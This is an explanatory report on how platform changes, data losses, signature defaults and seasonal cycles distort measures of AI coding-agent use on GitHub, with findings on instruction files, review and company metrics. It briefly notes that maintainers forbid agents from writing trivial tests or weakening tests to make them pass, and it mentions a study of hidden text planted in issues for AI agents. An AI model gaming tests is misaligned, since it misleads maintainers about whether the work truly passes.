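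GH Archive, which began in 2011, continuously copies the event feed, and many long-run studies of public activity depend on it. In *Missing events*, lukaszgryglicki (2023) reported a pull request, an issue and several comments that were missing from the archive. A later commenter explained that the feed shows up to 300 events on three pages of 100, but the archive's program read only the first page, so it could miss events when more than 100 arrived within a second. Reading all three pages every second would take 10,800 requests an hour, but GitHub allows an ordinary access token only 5,000.

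The archive therefore loses most when GitHub is busiest, and the losses grow as GitHub does. In *How much should you trust your OSS data*, Vargas and Nesbitt (2026) found that the archive captured 14% fewer events in 2025 than in 2024. They estimate that it has captured about half of events since 2025, and perhaps as few as 20% of some types in 2026. Pushes to public projects grew by about 25% in GitHub's 2025 reporting year. If all events grew that fast, the archive's capture rate in 2025 was 69% of its 2024 rate (0.86 ÷ 1.25). A 50% rate in 2025 would then imply a rate of about 73% in 2024, so the archive may already have been missing about a quarter of events before the heavy losses began.

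On 7 October 2025, GitHub removed commit summaries and counts from push events in its feed, along with several fields from pull request events. It had tested the change on 8 September. A search of push events for Claude Code's co-author line would have stopped finding results that week, even though the use of agents was growing quickly. GitHub described the change as "no loss of data", because programs can still request the missing details one item at a time. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) nevertheless ends its data in September 2025 and states that nobody can rebuild later commit-level research data from a public source. The time required supports the paper's claim, since at 5,000 requests an hour and one request per push, looking up the 82 million public pushes of an average month in 2025 would take almost two years.

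Commercial tools also lost data. Harness sells software that measures engineering teams from their GitHub data. Harness' *GitHub Commit Ingestion Breaking Change* explains that the product lost every commit made outside a pull request from 7 October 2025 until 5 January 2026, when the company had a workaround and began restoring the missing commits. These were only about 3.17% of its customers' commits, but a team that pushes straight to the main branch would have seemed to stop working for three months, and a dashboard saved in December would show different numbers for November than one saved in February.

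Missing data in GH Archive affected RedMonk's programming language rankings, which use the archive's pull requests. In April 2026, RedMonk reported an oddly low count for the second half of 2025 and suggested that either data was missing or developers were moving their work out of public repositories. The archive's losses are large enough to cause a fall by themselves. If pull requests rose 30% while the capture rate dropped from 73% to 50%, the recorded count would fall by 11%. RedMonk later switched to GitHub's main data service for its study of AI-marked commits. That service omits commits that developers have since overwritten or squashed, so combining its counts with the archive's in one series would create another break.

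Missing data can make counts unusable but leave shares nearly unchanged. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million items, directly from GitHub. In August the archive held only about 2% as many issues as the study's collection, a far heavier loss than Vargas and Nesbitt's 20%. Yet the two sources agreed closely on the share of issues that contained hidden text addressed to AI agents, the subject of the study.

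The archive can still give an accurate share of pull requests opened by agents if it loses events at random. Suppose agents open 100,000 of a million pull requests. If the archive keeps 2% of all pull requests, it holds 20,000, including 2,000 by agents, and the share is still 10%. But agents may work in bursts, and the archive loses the most events during bursts. If it keeps 2% of people's pull requests and only 1% of agents', the measured share falls to 5.3%. Nakibly and Babo's check is reassuring about hidden text in issues, but agents' pull requests need a similar test.

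### Outages

GitHub's search uses an index, a separate copy of its records arranged for fast lookup. Researchers who count AI marks with a search query are counting what is in the index, which failed more than once in April 2026. On 1 April, every code search failed for 2 hours and 20 minutes, and results then stayed out of date until late evening (GitHub, 2026). On 27 April, up to 65% of some kinds of search failed or timed out because somebody was copying data from GitHub through more than 600,000 internet addresses.

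Some pull request data stayed incomplete after the outage ended. Pingoru's *Incomplete pull request results in repositories* (2026) records that pages listing pull requests omitted some of them from 28 April to 1 May. No pull requests were lost, and the service that lists a single repository's pull requests without using search still returned all of them. An analyst who searched for agents' pull requests on 28 April and again on 5 May could have mistaken the restored results for a week of rapid growth. Counting the same past week on both dates would have exposed the problem.

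Most index failures are too small to be mistaken for AI adoption. For example, GitHub (2025) reported that up to 1.5% of repositories were missing in September 2025.

Company dashboards also have gaps. In April 2025, GitHub found a bug that had made customers' Copilot use look too low for 28 days. It corrected the figures within two days (GitHub, 2025), but customers who had already exported them would need to export them again.

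Outages can also reduce the activity itself. On 6 August 2026, a large share of automated workflow runs failed to start or finish during an incident that lasted almost eleven hours, according to GitHub (2026). Developers often rerun failed jobs, and each rerun keeps its run's ID but gets a new attempt number, so counting attempts could make the same outage look like a burst of activity. Płoński (2026), in *I Analyzed 4.5 Years of GitHub Incidents. Here Is What Changed*, found that at least one GitHub service had an open incident about 3% of the time from 2022 to 2024, 6.2% in 2025 and 9.8% in 2026 up to September. Noise from outages is therefore growing over the same years as agent use.

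### Reporting years and unfinished months

Octoverse's reporting year ended on 31 August in 2025, according to It's FOSS, and on 30 September in 2026, according to EconoTimes. September 2025 falls in neither year, although GitHub included that month when it recalculated the earlier commit total.

Dividing one report's headline total by the other's therefore measures thirteen months of growth. Merged pull requests rose from 518.7 million to 1.3 billion, a factor of 2.5. If growth was steady, they rose over twelve months by a factor of 2.5 to the power 12/13, or about 2.3. The closing month also matters because people tend to compare it with the months before. August is a holiday month in much of the northern hemisphere, and in September people return to school and work.

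The most recent month in a dataset is often incomplete. Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by agents and by humans both fell by about half in April 2026, so they concluded that the archive had captured only part of the month and ended their series in March. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which counted repositories in June 2026, found that new repositories declined from March onwards. It attributes the decline partly to a real trend and partly to undercounting of recent months, and only a later count could separate the two.

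### Free plans, default signatures and prices

Some platform changes alter what people do but leave the records intact. GitHub launched a free version of Copilot in late 2024 and says the launch coincided with a jump in sign-ups that exceeded its projections. More than 36 million developers joined in the year to August 2025, and almost 80% of new users tried Copilot in their first week, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025). Some of them probably joined for Copilot, while others would have joined anyway and tried it because it was free and GitHub offered it to them.

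A wave of newcomers can also distort averages. Suppose 144 million established developers each make ten commits a month, and 36 million newcomers each make two. The average falls from 10 to 8.4 commits, although the established developers are as active as before. An analyst could conclude that AI is making programmers less active, when the drop mostly reflects that it has become easier to start.

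Changes to default signatures can distort measures of AI use. In March 2026, version 1.110 of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, added a setting that credits Copilot as a commit's co-author. The setting was off by default until Microsoft turned it on in April, according to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*. The credit then appeared on commits whose authors hadn't used Copilot, and Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, as TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports. VS Code had just moved to weekly releases, according to GitHub (2026), so the new default could reach many users within days and disappear almost as fast, which would appear in monthly data as a temporary rise in commits credited to Copilot.

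Some false signatures remain in project histories, and few projects are likely to remove them. 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile phone networks, opened an issue to remove one from a single commit (3GPP, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*).

The bug undermines the usual assumption that a search for marks almost never flags human work. Suppose AI helps with 300 of 1,000 commits and 30 of those carry a mark. The disclosure rate is 10%, and the marked share of all commits is 3%. If the editor then adds Copilot's line to 50 of the 700 human commits, the marked share rises to 8%. Dividing that by the old disclosure rate gives an estimated AI-assisted share of 80%, although the true share is still 30%.

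Other tools' defaults are less erratic but affect the data just as much. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) uses 7.8 million commits by 185,517 people, all found through the co-author line that Claude Code adds by default. If Anthropic switched that default off, the series would collapse regardless of how many people still used the tool. The census of October 2025 data found only 843 Codex commits, but by March 2026 Codex's command-line tool added a co-author line by default, according to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026). A series that spans both dates would show Codex commits rising from almost nothing, partly because of the new line.

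Prices and usage limits mostly affect how heavily people use a tool. Suppose 100 people pay a flat monthly fee for an agent. Ten run it overnight and make 50 commits a day each, while the other 90 make five each. If a new limit stops the overnight runs and cuts those ten users to ten commits a day each, the daily total falls 42%, from 950 to 550, though nobody has stopped using the tool. Prices and limits change often. GitHub, for instance, announced new individual Copilot plans from 1 June 2026.

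A faulty rate limit can show up in activity data. On 9 April 2026, GitHub's systems mistakenly applied one installation's rate limit to every user. About 84% of requests for new Copilot agent sessions were delayed, some by 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. This would appear as a collapse in an hourly chart but would mostly disappear from a daily one because the queued jobs ran later.

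### Weekly and yearly cycles

Programming follows the working week. GitHub's early post *Still Committing Like Crazy* gives a full week of daily counts:

| Day | Pushes | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 40,185 | 99,533 |
| Monday | 75,496 | 412,882 |
| Tuesday | 83,922 | 289,867 |
| Wednesday | 83,406 | 277,453 |
| Thursday | 82,141 | 210,362 |
| Friday | 71,830 | 187,456 |
| Saturday | 35,405 | 153,282 |

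In GitHub's figures, an average weekend day had 48% as many pushes as an average weekday. The figures are also noisy. For example, Monday had 10% fewer pushes than Tuesday but 42% more commits, perhaps because somebody uploaded a large existing project.

The weekly cycle affects monthly totals because months contain different numbers of weekdays. February 2026 had 20 weekdays and 8 weekend days, and March had 22 and 9. If a weekend day has 0.48 times the activity of a weekday, March would have about 10% more activity than February even if developers' behavior didn't change. Analysts can remove this effect by dividing each month's total by its number of weekday-equivalents.

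Holidays, school terms and events add yearly cycles. Students start projects when term begins, and every October Hacktoberfest encourages contributions to open-source projects. Christmas lowers activity in the fourth quarter, which makes the first quarter look strong by comparison. *GitHub data shows Australia's global open-source rise* (Tarre, 2026) reports that developers' pushes and pull requests to public projects in other economies rose 16% from the last quarter of 2025 to the first of 2026. If seasonal effects put activity at 95% of normal in the fourth quarter and 102% in the first, the underlying rise would be 8%. Comparing the 16% with growth in earlier first quarters would be fairer than comparing it with growth in every quarter since 2020.

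AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that code production dips every April in the roughly one million critical open-source repositories it tracks. It doesn't give a cause. Easter may contribute, but it fell on 31 March in 2024, 20 April in 2025 and 5 April in 2026, so the timing of its effect changes from year to year.

In 2026 the usual April dip coincided with AI companies cutting subsidies for heavy use, a GitHub search failure and a change to VS Code's default. AI World found that human-authored pull requests fell in both April and May. Seasonality could explain the April fall but not obviously the May one. Some of the fall may come from relabeling, since a pull request no longer counts as human-authored once a tool starts signing it. The agent share rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, despite the seasonal dip and the subsidy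 cuts.

The April dip also inflates any growth figure that starts in April. In August 2026 Campbell reported that GitHub's monthly commits had doubled in four months. If April runs 10% below August's seasonal level, a seasonally adjusted rise of 80% would appear as a doubling, even if GitHub had not changed what it counted.

### Do agents fill in the weekend?

If agents work at the same pace all week, a smaller weekend dip in pushes could be a sign that they do much of the work. Suppose agents make 40 of every 100 weekday pushes and keep that pace at weekends, while people's pushes fall to 48% of their weekday level. A weekend day then has 0.48 × 60 + 40 ≈ 69 pushes, so the dip is 31%, compared with 52% if people made all the pushes.

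The weekend dip in activity is a poor measure of how much people use agents, because an agent that a developer supervises at her desk stops when she goes home. Dey and colleagues found that many rule-following bots were active mostly during human working hours for the same reason. An unchanged dip would therefore be compatible with heavy agent use. A smaller dip would be better evidence of unattended agents, though spam accounts, longer working weeks and hobbyists joining through free plans would also shrink it.

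GH Archive's missing events could make weekend activity appear to rise relative to weekday activity. Suppose the archive can record at most 100 events a second, and GitHub has 150 a second on weekdays and 72 at weekends. The real weekend rate is 48% of the weekday rate, but the recorded one is 72%. As GitHub grows, the recorded percentage would rise even if everybody kept the same hours.

A proper test of whether agents run while their users are away needs a complete source and separate weekend ratios for marked and unmarked work. Nakibly and Babo's crawl would support this test because it has complete coverage and records when each pull request was created. A much smaller weekend dip in marked pull requests than in the rest would be good evidence that agents run during their users' time off.

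### Adjusting a series

Seasonal adjustment divides each month's figure by its seasonal factor, the month's usual level relative to an average month. Suppose a count is 100 in November and 70 in December, an apparent fall of 30%. If past years give factors of 1.05 and 0.80, the calculation is:

| Month | Recorded | Seasonal factor | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | 100 | 1.05 | 95.2 |
| December | 70 | 0.80 | 87.5 |

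Activity fell 30% in December, but 8% after adjusting for the usual holiday decline, so the holidays account for most of the drop.

Year-on-year comparison is simpler. It divides this December's figure by last December's, which cancels the seasonal factor if it is the same in both years. But the result lags. If a series passes 150 in June 2025, reaches 200 in December and then stays flat, year-on-year growth in June 2026 is still 33%, although the series hasn't grown for six months. Changes in how the data is recorded also don't cancel. Commit counts from the event feed can't be compared between September 2025 and September 2026, because the feed stopped including them in between.

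When a documented change shifts a series, analysts often add a dummy variable, which equals 0 before the date of the change and 1 afterwards. A simple model is

log *y* = *a* + *bt* + *dD* + *e*,

where *y* is the count, *t* the month, *D* the dummy and *e* the noise. The number *b* captures steady growth, and *d* captures the jump. Suppose marked commits run 100, 110, 121, then a tool switches on its signature and the next three months are 266, 293 and 322. The model finds growth of 10% a month and a jump of *d* = 0.69, which means a doubling. The raw series more than tripled, but without the new signature it would have risen by 61%.

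A dummy cannot separate the effect of a platform change from that of a better model released in the same week, because *d* includes both. It also assumes a single, lasting shift, so it suits a changed default much better than the losses in GH Archive, which worsened month by month. To correct for those losses, the analyst needs a second source to estimate the capture rate in each period. Adding a dummy for every month that looks unusual can make almost any theory fit the data, so the dates should come from platform notices, not from the chart.

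All of this can be checked against a placebo series, which passes through the same recording system but which AI adoption shouldn't move much. Human commits in Khosravani and Mockus's data played this role in April 2026. If agent and human commits both fall by half, the cause is almost certainly the recording. Dependabot's commits are another candidate, since Dependabot follows rules and is unlikely to slow down when people adopt agents.

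Human commits are an imperfect placebo because agents replace some of them and some unmarked AI work is counted among them, so it is safer to use several placebos. Analysts can also test the method by fitting the dummy at twenty placebo dates, when nothing happened. If five of those dates produce a jump as large as the real one, the real one isn't unusual.

All of these methods need historical data, and there is little for coding agents. Claude Code appeared in beta in February 2025 and became generally available that May, so by early December 2026 its data covered only one complete December. From that alone, an analyst can't tell a holiday dip from other changes that month. Suppose a new tool's use grows 20% a month, but the holidays reduce December use to 80% of the trend. Recorded use then falls 4% in December and rises 50% in January, and commentators may credit the January rise to a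 product launched after New Year.

One solution is to take seasonal factors from an older series, such as all commits, and check whether the conclusion depends on them. In the scan of critical packages, Claude Code's co-author lines rose 3.4-fold, from 97 in December 2025 to 325 in January. Dividing the December count by a seasonal factor of 0.80 reduces the rise to 2.7-fold, so the holidays can't explain most of it. That factor could be wrong, since agents may keep running through Christmas, but no plausible value would remove the increase.

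GitHub deletes or stops showing some data before it can reveal seasonal patterns, so someone has to save it. GitHub shows a repository's visits and copies only for the latest fourteen days. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports 161,210 copies of its repository by 15,682 distinct users in the second half of August 2026, and nobody can now find out whether that was high or low for the time of year. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of workflow runs that involve AI agents, reports that GitHub deletes the logs of public runs after at most 90 days and the run records after 400 days. The run records therefore allow only one year-on-year comparison, and an analyst who wants to know what a normal December looks like has to save each December's records before they expire.

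## Changes in how developers work

A series can be complete and seasonally adjusted and still show only that developers are doing more of what they did before. Evidence of changed practice comes from shares, sizes and durations more than from totals, and each kind can also move for reasons unrelated to practice:

| Question | Evidence in the records | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts? | Share of pull requests that an agent started | A tool starts signing its work |
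| Who reviews? | Share of merged pull requests with a human comment | More one-person projects enter the data |
| How large are changes? | Median lines per commit or pull request | Maintainers start squashing commits |
| What do projects write down for agents? | Instruction files and their contents | A tool generates the file |
| How long does review take? | Time from first human review to merge | Reviewers go on holiday |
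| What do people test? | Test plans and test files in pull requests | Developers move tests into the commits that add features |

### Instruction files

Instruction files are the clearest evidence of a new practice, because developers didn't need them before agents existed. An agent usually starts a task with no information about a project's conventions, so maintainers write them down in a file such as AGENTS.md, which many agents read, or CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. Ana might use hers to tell the agent to run the leap-year tests before it reports a fix as finished.

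For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked all 22,854 GitHub repositories that his search returned on 16 October 2026. Each had at least 1,000 stars, a push in the past 90 days and one of thirteen languages as its main language. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their top folder. The share was 59.6% among the 89 most-starred projects, 40.8% for TypeScript and 13.0% for C.

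Tracking a single filename would give a misleading picture of the trend. From January to August 2025, 73.7% of new adopters of instruction files for coding agents started with CLAUDE.md. Since May 2026, only 17.1% have, because most now start with AGENTS.md. Among the 2,388 projects with both files, 1,540 use CLAUDE.md only to point to AGENTS.md.

The median project has 818 words of instructions. Zarzycki used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements and sort them by topic. About half of the projects have a rule that the agent must verify its work before declaring it done, and nearly as many have rules about writing tests. Of the files with rules on testing, 8.1% forbid writing trivial tests and 4.9% forbid weakening a test to make it pass, which suggests that maintainers had seen agents do both. The topic figures are less reliable than the file counts, since Zarzycki's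 own labels for a small sample matched the models' broad topics only 43–50% of the time.

Some of these files may reflect little effort, since about 16% contain text typical of a command that makes the agent draft its own instructions. But projects edited 82% of all instruction sets after creating them, and edited the generated ones about as often as the rest, so most files were not abandoned after a brief trial.

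In 41.7% of projects with instruction files for agents, at least one AI-marked commit created or edited those files, so agents probably help to write their own rules. The instructions can also affect whether commits are marked. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting an AI and 3.5% require it, while rules on pull requests more often require disclosure than forbid it. Zarzycki predicted that projects with a higher share of marked commits would write more rules about the agent's behaviour, but they wrote slightly fewer.

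The scan of critical packages suggests that projects don't usually write an instruction file before agents begin contributing, so the file may not be a useful early sign of agent use. In July 2026, 353 of the 5,682 repositories scanned had an instruction file, and 228 of those also had a marked commit from the previous year. The file came first in 94 projects, the marked commit came first in 98, and both appeared on the same day in 36. The median gap between the two was zero.

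The files are therefore a sign that adoption is happening, but they don't give advance notice of it. In individual cases, it is uncertain whether the instruction file or the first marked commit came first, because the scan could not detect marked commits from before August 2025 or instruction files since deleted. The files may be more useful for finding hidden use, since the other 125 projects had instructions for agents but no marked commits.

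The scan's 6.2% is far below Zarzycki's 26.3%, mainly because they cover different projects. Many critical packages are dormant, but even if every file belonged to one of the 3,533 active repositories, the share among those repositories would be only 10%.

### Size and type of changes

Robbes and colleagues compared the size of commits by people, bots and agents. They used only projects with both agent files and marked agent commits, so that fewer unmarked agent commits would be counted as human.

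| Median per commit | Bots | People | People with agents, or agents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Lines deleted | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Files changed | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A quarter of AI-assisted commits added more than 114 lines, while a quarter of human commits added more than 41. Developers may have changed how they work by giving agents whole tasks and committing each result in one piece, or agents may write more lines for the same job. Part of the gap comes from squashing, because a squashed commit counts entirely as AI-assisted if any part of it was.

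Robbes and colleagues classified 790 randomly chosen Claude Code commits by purpose. New features made up 35.7%, bug fixes 29.9%, and routine chores such as updating dependencies 7.1%. An earlier study of 88,704 human commits found 17% features, 27% fixes and 31% chores. The comparison is rough because projects that use agents tend to be younger and have more left to build, and because bots such as Dependabot already do many of the chores.

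Khosravani and Mockus concluded instead that Claude Code's commits are mainly maintenance. The two results are compatible if every commit that doesn't add a new feature counts as maintenance, since those commits make up 64% of the Robbes sample.

Commits devoted to tests were 5.4% of that sample, about the same share as for people. This figure doesn't measure how much agents test, because a commit that adds a feature and its tests counts as a feature. *VeeReview* (2026) takes a more promising approach: it checks agents' pull requests for evidence that somebody verified the change, and compares them with matched human pull requests.

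### Acceptance and review of agents' pull requests

Most research on whether maintainers accept agents' work uses AIDev, the pull request dataset that ends in July 2025. Researchers usually use its curated subset of 33,596 pull requests by five agents in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars.

The acceptance rate for agents' pull requests depends on which ones a study includes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests (61%) in repositories with at least 500 stars. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) included only bug fixes and excluded Codex, the agent with the most pull requests. It found that maintainers had rejected 46% of 3,225. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which summarises this research, maintainers merged Claude Code's pull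 requests less often than human-written ones by the same developers in the same projects. That comparison is more informative than a raw rate because it controls for project and developer.

A rejection isn't always a judgement on the code. The same summary reports that most of the rejected pull requests checked by hand were abandoned by reviewers, were duplicates, or failed builds or tests. When a developer merges the best of several attempts at a task, the others also count as rejections.

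Evidence on who reviews agents' work is harder to interpret. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that only 39.7% of agents' pull requests in the curated AIDev data received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. But Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. If a developer comments on a pull request from an agent she launched, the data therefore show a comment from someone other than the author if she used Copilot, but not if she used Codex.

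For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full histories of projects that use agents. Agents' pull requests got either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on whether the developer who launched the agent is counted as a reviewer or as the author. The trend over time was clearer. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the steady rate of about 14% for human pull requests.

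This looks like developers becoming more careful, but another study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents. Both findings can be true if more pull requests get a review but each review is lighter.

Review time is a poor measure of the change under review. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that the text and basic facts of a new pull request could predict whether maintainers would merge it, but only modestly explained the time to merge. The paper suggests that reviewers' availability and each team's habits matter more. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours, though this may reflect which projects used it. He also found that agents'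 code was less likely than people's to contain warning signs of security flaws (odds ratio 0.63).

Some researchers expect human code review to disappear. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now find defects, enforce style and spread knowledge more cheaply than people, and that requiring people to check agents' code only creates a queue and an appearance of safety. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from 3,109 pull requests. Maintainers merged 68% of the pull requests that only people had commented on and 45% of those that only review bots had commented on. But people may not comment on pull requests they don't want, so the gap doesn't show that human review improved anything. The data are also from 2025, so they can't show what agents can check in late 2026.

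### Speed and code quality after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines how projects change after adopting an agent. It compares 806 GitHub repositories with at least ten stars that added a Cursor instruction file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar repositories that did not. Its difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. For example, if adopters' commits rose 30% while similar projects' rose 10%, the estimated effect of Cursor would be roughly 20 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is consistent with their trends before adoption.

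Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, and their commits rose 55%, but these gains had disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose 30% on average and code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose 42%, and both remained higher.

Much of the decline in quality came from having more code. Once He and colleagues allowed for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and the rise in complexity shrank to 9%. Added complexity probably doesn't explain why the speed-up faded, since they estimate that complexity would have had to triple to cancel it. They think many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. The instruction file stays in the repository after a developer stops using Cursor, so the study's averages include developers who had quit.

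These results describe tools from 2024 and early 2025, but they are still a reason not to assume that a jump in the month after adoption will last.

### What companies measure internally

Companies can see private work, usage logs and job titles, so their data can show changes in practice that public repositories hide. The common metrics are less standard than their names suggest:

| Metric | Typical calculation | Weakness |
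|---|---|---|
| Suggestion acceptance | Accepted suggestions ÷ suggestions shown | Ignores later edits and doesn't apply to agents |
| Active users | People with any recorded use in a period | One accepted line counts as much as 10,000 |
| Review time | First human review to merge, or first commit to merge | Changes if a bot's comment starts the clock |
| Share written by AI | AI-written lines ÷ all lines, or labelled pull requests ÷ all | The two versions can differ widely |

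The acceptance rate of AI suggestions is a poor measure of how much code AI writes. According to Robbes and colleagues, developers at Meta accepted 22% of the suggestions from the company's internal assistant, which produced 8% of the company's code. Review time depends even more on how it is defined. If a bot comments after one minute, a person reviews after ten hours and the code is merged two hours later, review took two hours when measured from the person's review and almost twelve when measured from the bot's comment.

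*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent company study. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

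Only part of that doubling can be clearly attributed to AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change. Output rose about 12% on adoption and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, so it is unclear from these data whether better models or something else caused it. Estimates of the average effect of adoption alone range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

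The same records show a clear change in practice:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI-written | Near 0% | About 90% |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total. The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold, while the number with a human review rose about 2.4-fold and the number with a human comment about 1.7-fold. The pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and most of each reviewer's extra work was approving pull requests without a comment. Reverts stayed flat as a share of pull requests, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would not detect code that nobody understands any more.

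The company gave its staff unlimited AI budgets and wanted the tools to succeed, so He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The company had no part in the analysis.

Vendors' datasets are often larger but need more caution. Companies that sell AI tools benefit from reporting speed-ups, while those that sell measurement dashboards benefit from reporting problems the dashboards would reveal. The measurement companies' data also cover only customers who chose to buy their product. Robbes and colleagues criticise white papers by GitClear, a code analytics company, which reported more duplicated and quickly rewritten code after Copilot's release. GitClear had no record of who used Copilot, so other causes could explain the rise. A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, cited by He and colleagues, found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks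 when an engineer used AI most. Microsoft sells Copilot, and engineers may use AI most in the weeks when they have the most work to finish.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 engineers use an agent, and managers start publishing a list of who does. If the other 40 each open the agent once a month, monthly active use rises from 60% to 100% even though nobody's work changes.

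In 2026 several large companies tried something similar with tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and vendors charge for. 虎嗅网's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) reports that Amazon ranked employees by their activity on its AI platform, and that some soon ran pointless tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon shut the ranking down. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard covering more than 85,000 colleagues, who used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used about 281 billion. The leaderboard closed two days after the press reported on it.

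虎嗅网 also reports that 26 Meta employees sued over layoffs, alleging that the company had considered token use when choosing whom to dismiss and had kept counting it while people were on sick or maternity leave.

Amazon responded by continuing to track token use and code activity but no longer rewarding them. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026), its revised guidance for engineers treats these measures as useful signals that can add cost or complexity when managers turn them into targets. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon also asks staff to recognise when AI doesn't help. But employees who know their managers can see the numbers may still treat them as targets, especially during layoffs.

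Researchers can check whether developers gamed a measure, as He and colleagues did at a company that wanted to double its pull requests. The easiest way to cheat would have been to split work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and features grew faster than routine work. Output barely moved when the company announced the target and rose when each developer started using AI. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make large-scale gaming unlikely, but they can't show that the extra code was useful. Pull requests would also grow if AI tools wrote longer code.

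Token counts are a worse measure of output than pull requests. At the same company, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Harder tasks, longer-running agents or waste could each explain the difference.

Company policy has also pushed token use up and then down within a few months. In the spring, executives praised heavy users. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use. In July, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) quoted a consultant who said that big companies' token bills had been doubling almost every other month. At a company that introduced a cap, tokens per developer could rise and then fall during 2026 even if its engineers wrote, reviewed and tested software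 the same way all year.

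## From coding activity to shipped software

Tokens, commits and pull requests measure work in progress, and they can all rise without more software reaching users. Data from app stores, game shops and release pages come closer to measuring the outcome because they count finished products.

### Judge's argument

In September 2025 a developer who had been an early fan of AI coding used counts of finished products to argue against it. Shovelware is cheap software that people churn out in bulk, and Judge (2025), in *Where's the Shovelware?*, asked why there wasn't more of it. His argument has four steps:

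1. Many developers use AI and say that it makes them extraordinarily productive.
2. Developers who were that productive would publish far more apps, games, websites and code.
3. Counts of new mobile apps, games, web addresses and public GitHub repositories had not jumped since AI coding tools spread.
4. The claims are therefore exaggerated, and developers who find the tools slow should trust their own judgement.

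Judge had also tested himself after reading METR's finding that developers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly. For six weeks he estimated how long each task would take by hand, then flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI. He was a median of 21% slower with AI. The results were too noisy to show whether it helped or hurt, but he could rule out a doubling of his speed.

As with Answer.AI's count of package releases, flat totals are better evidence against very large claims than against moderate ones. If a share *s* of developers multiplies its output by *m* and everyone else carries on as before, total output changes by a factor of

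1 + *s*(*m* − 1).

Judge's data don't support his conclusion that "Nobody is shipping more than before." If half of all developers had become ten times as productive, total output would have risen 5.5-fold, an obvious increase. But if a fifth had become 30% more productive, total output would have risen by 6%, which is easy to miss in a noisy chart.

### Objections to the argument

In *I've got your shovelware right here*, Searls (2025) pointed out that much of the data in the charts ended around March or April 2025, just as coding agents became useful and too early to show their effect. Claude Code became generally available only that May. Searls added that few people were using agents even in late summer, and described a team with an unlimited budget for Anthropic's models in which no developer had used the account in August.

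The app-store charts were also doubtful. One reader who tried to check them suspected that they were a statistics website's placeholder images, with the real figures behind a paywall, mainly because the Google Play chart peaked at 140,000 new apps a month, far above other estimates. That peak is not absurd, since Demirer and colleagues, who bought weekly snapshots of the store, found over 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020. They also found that the long decline stopped around January 2025, at about 42,000 a month. The reader's own source gave roughly 20,000 for that time, so trackers can differ by a factor of two.

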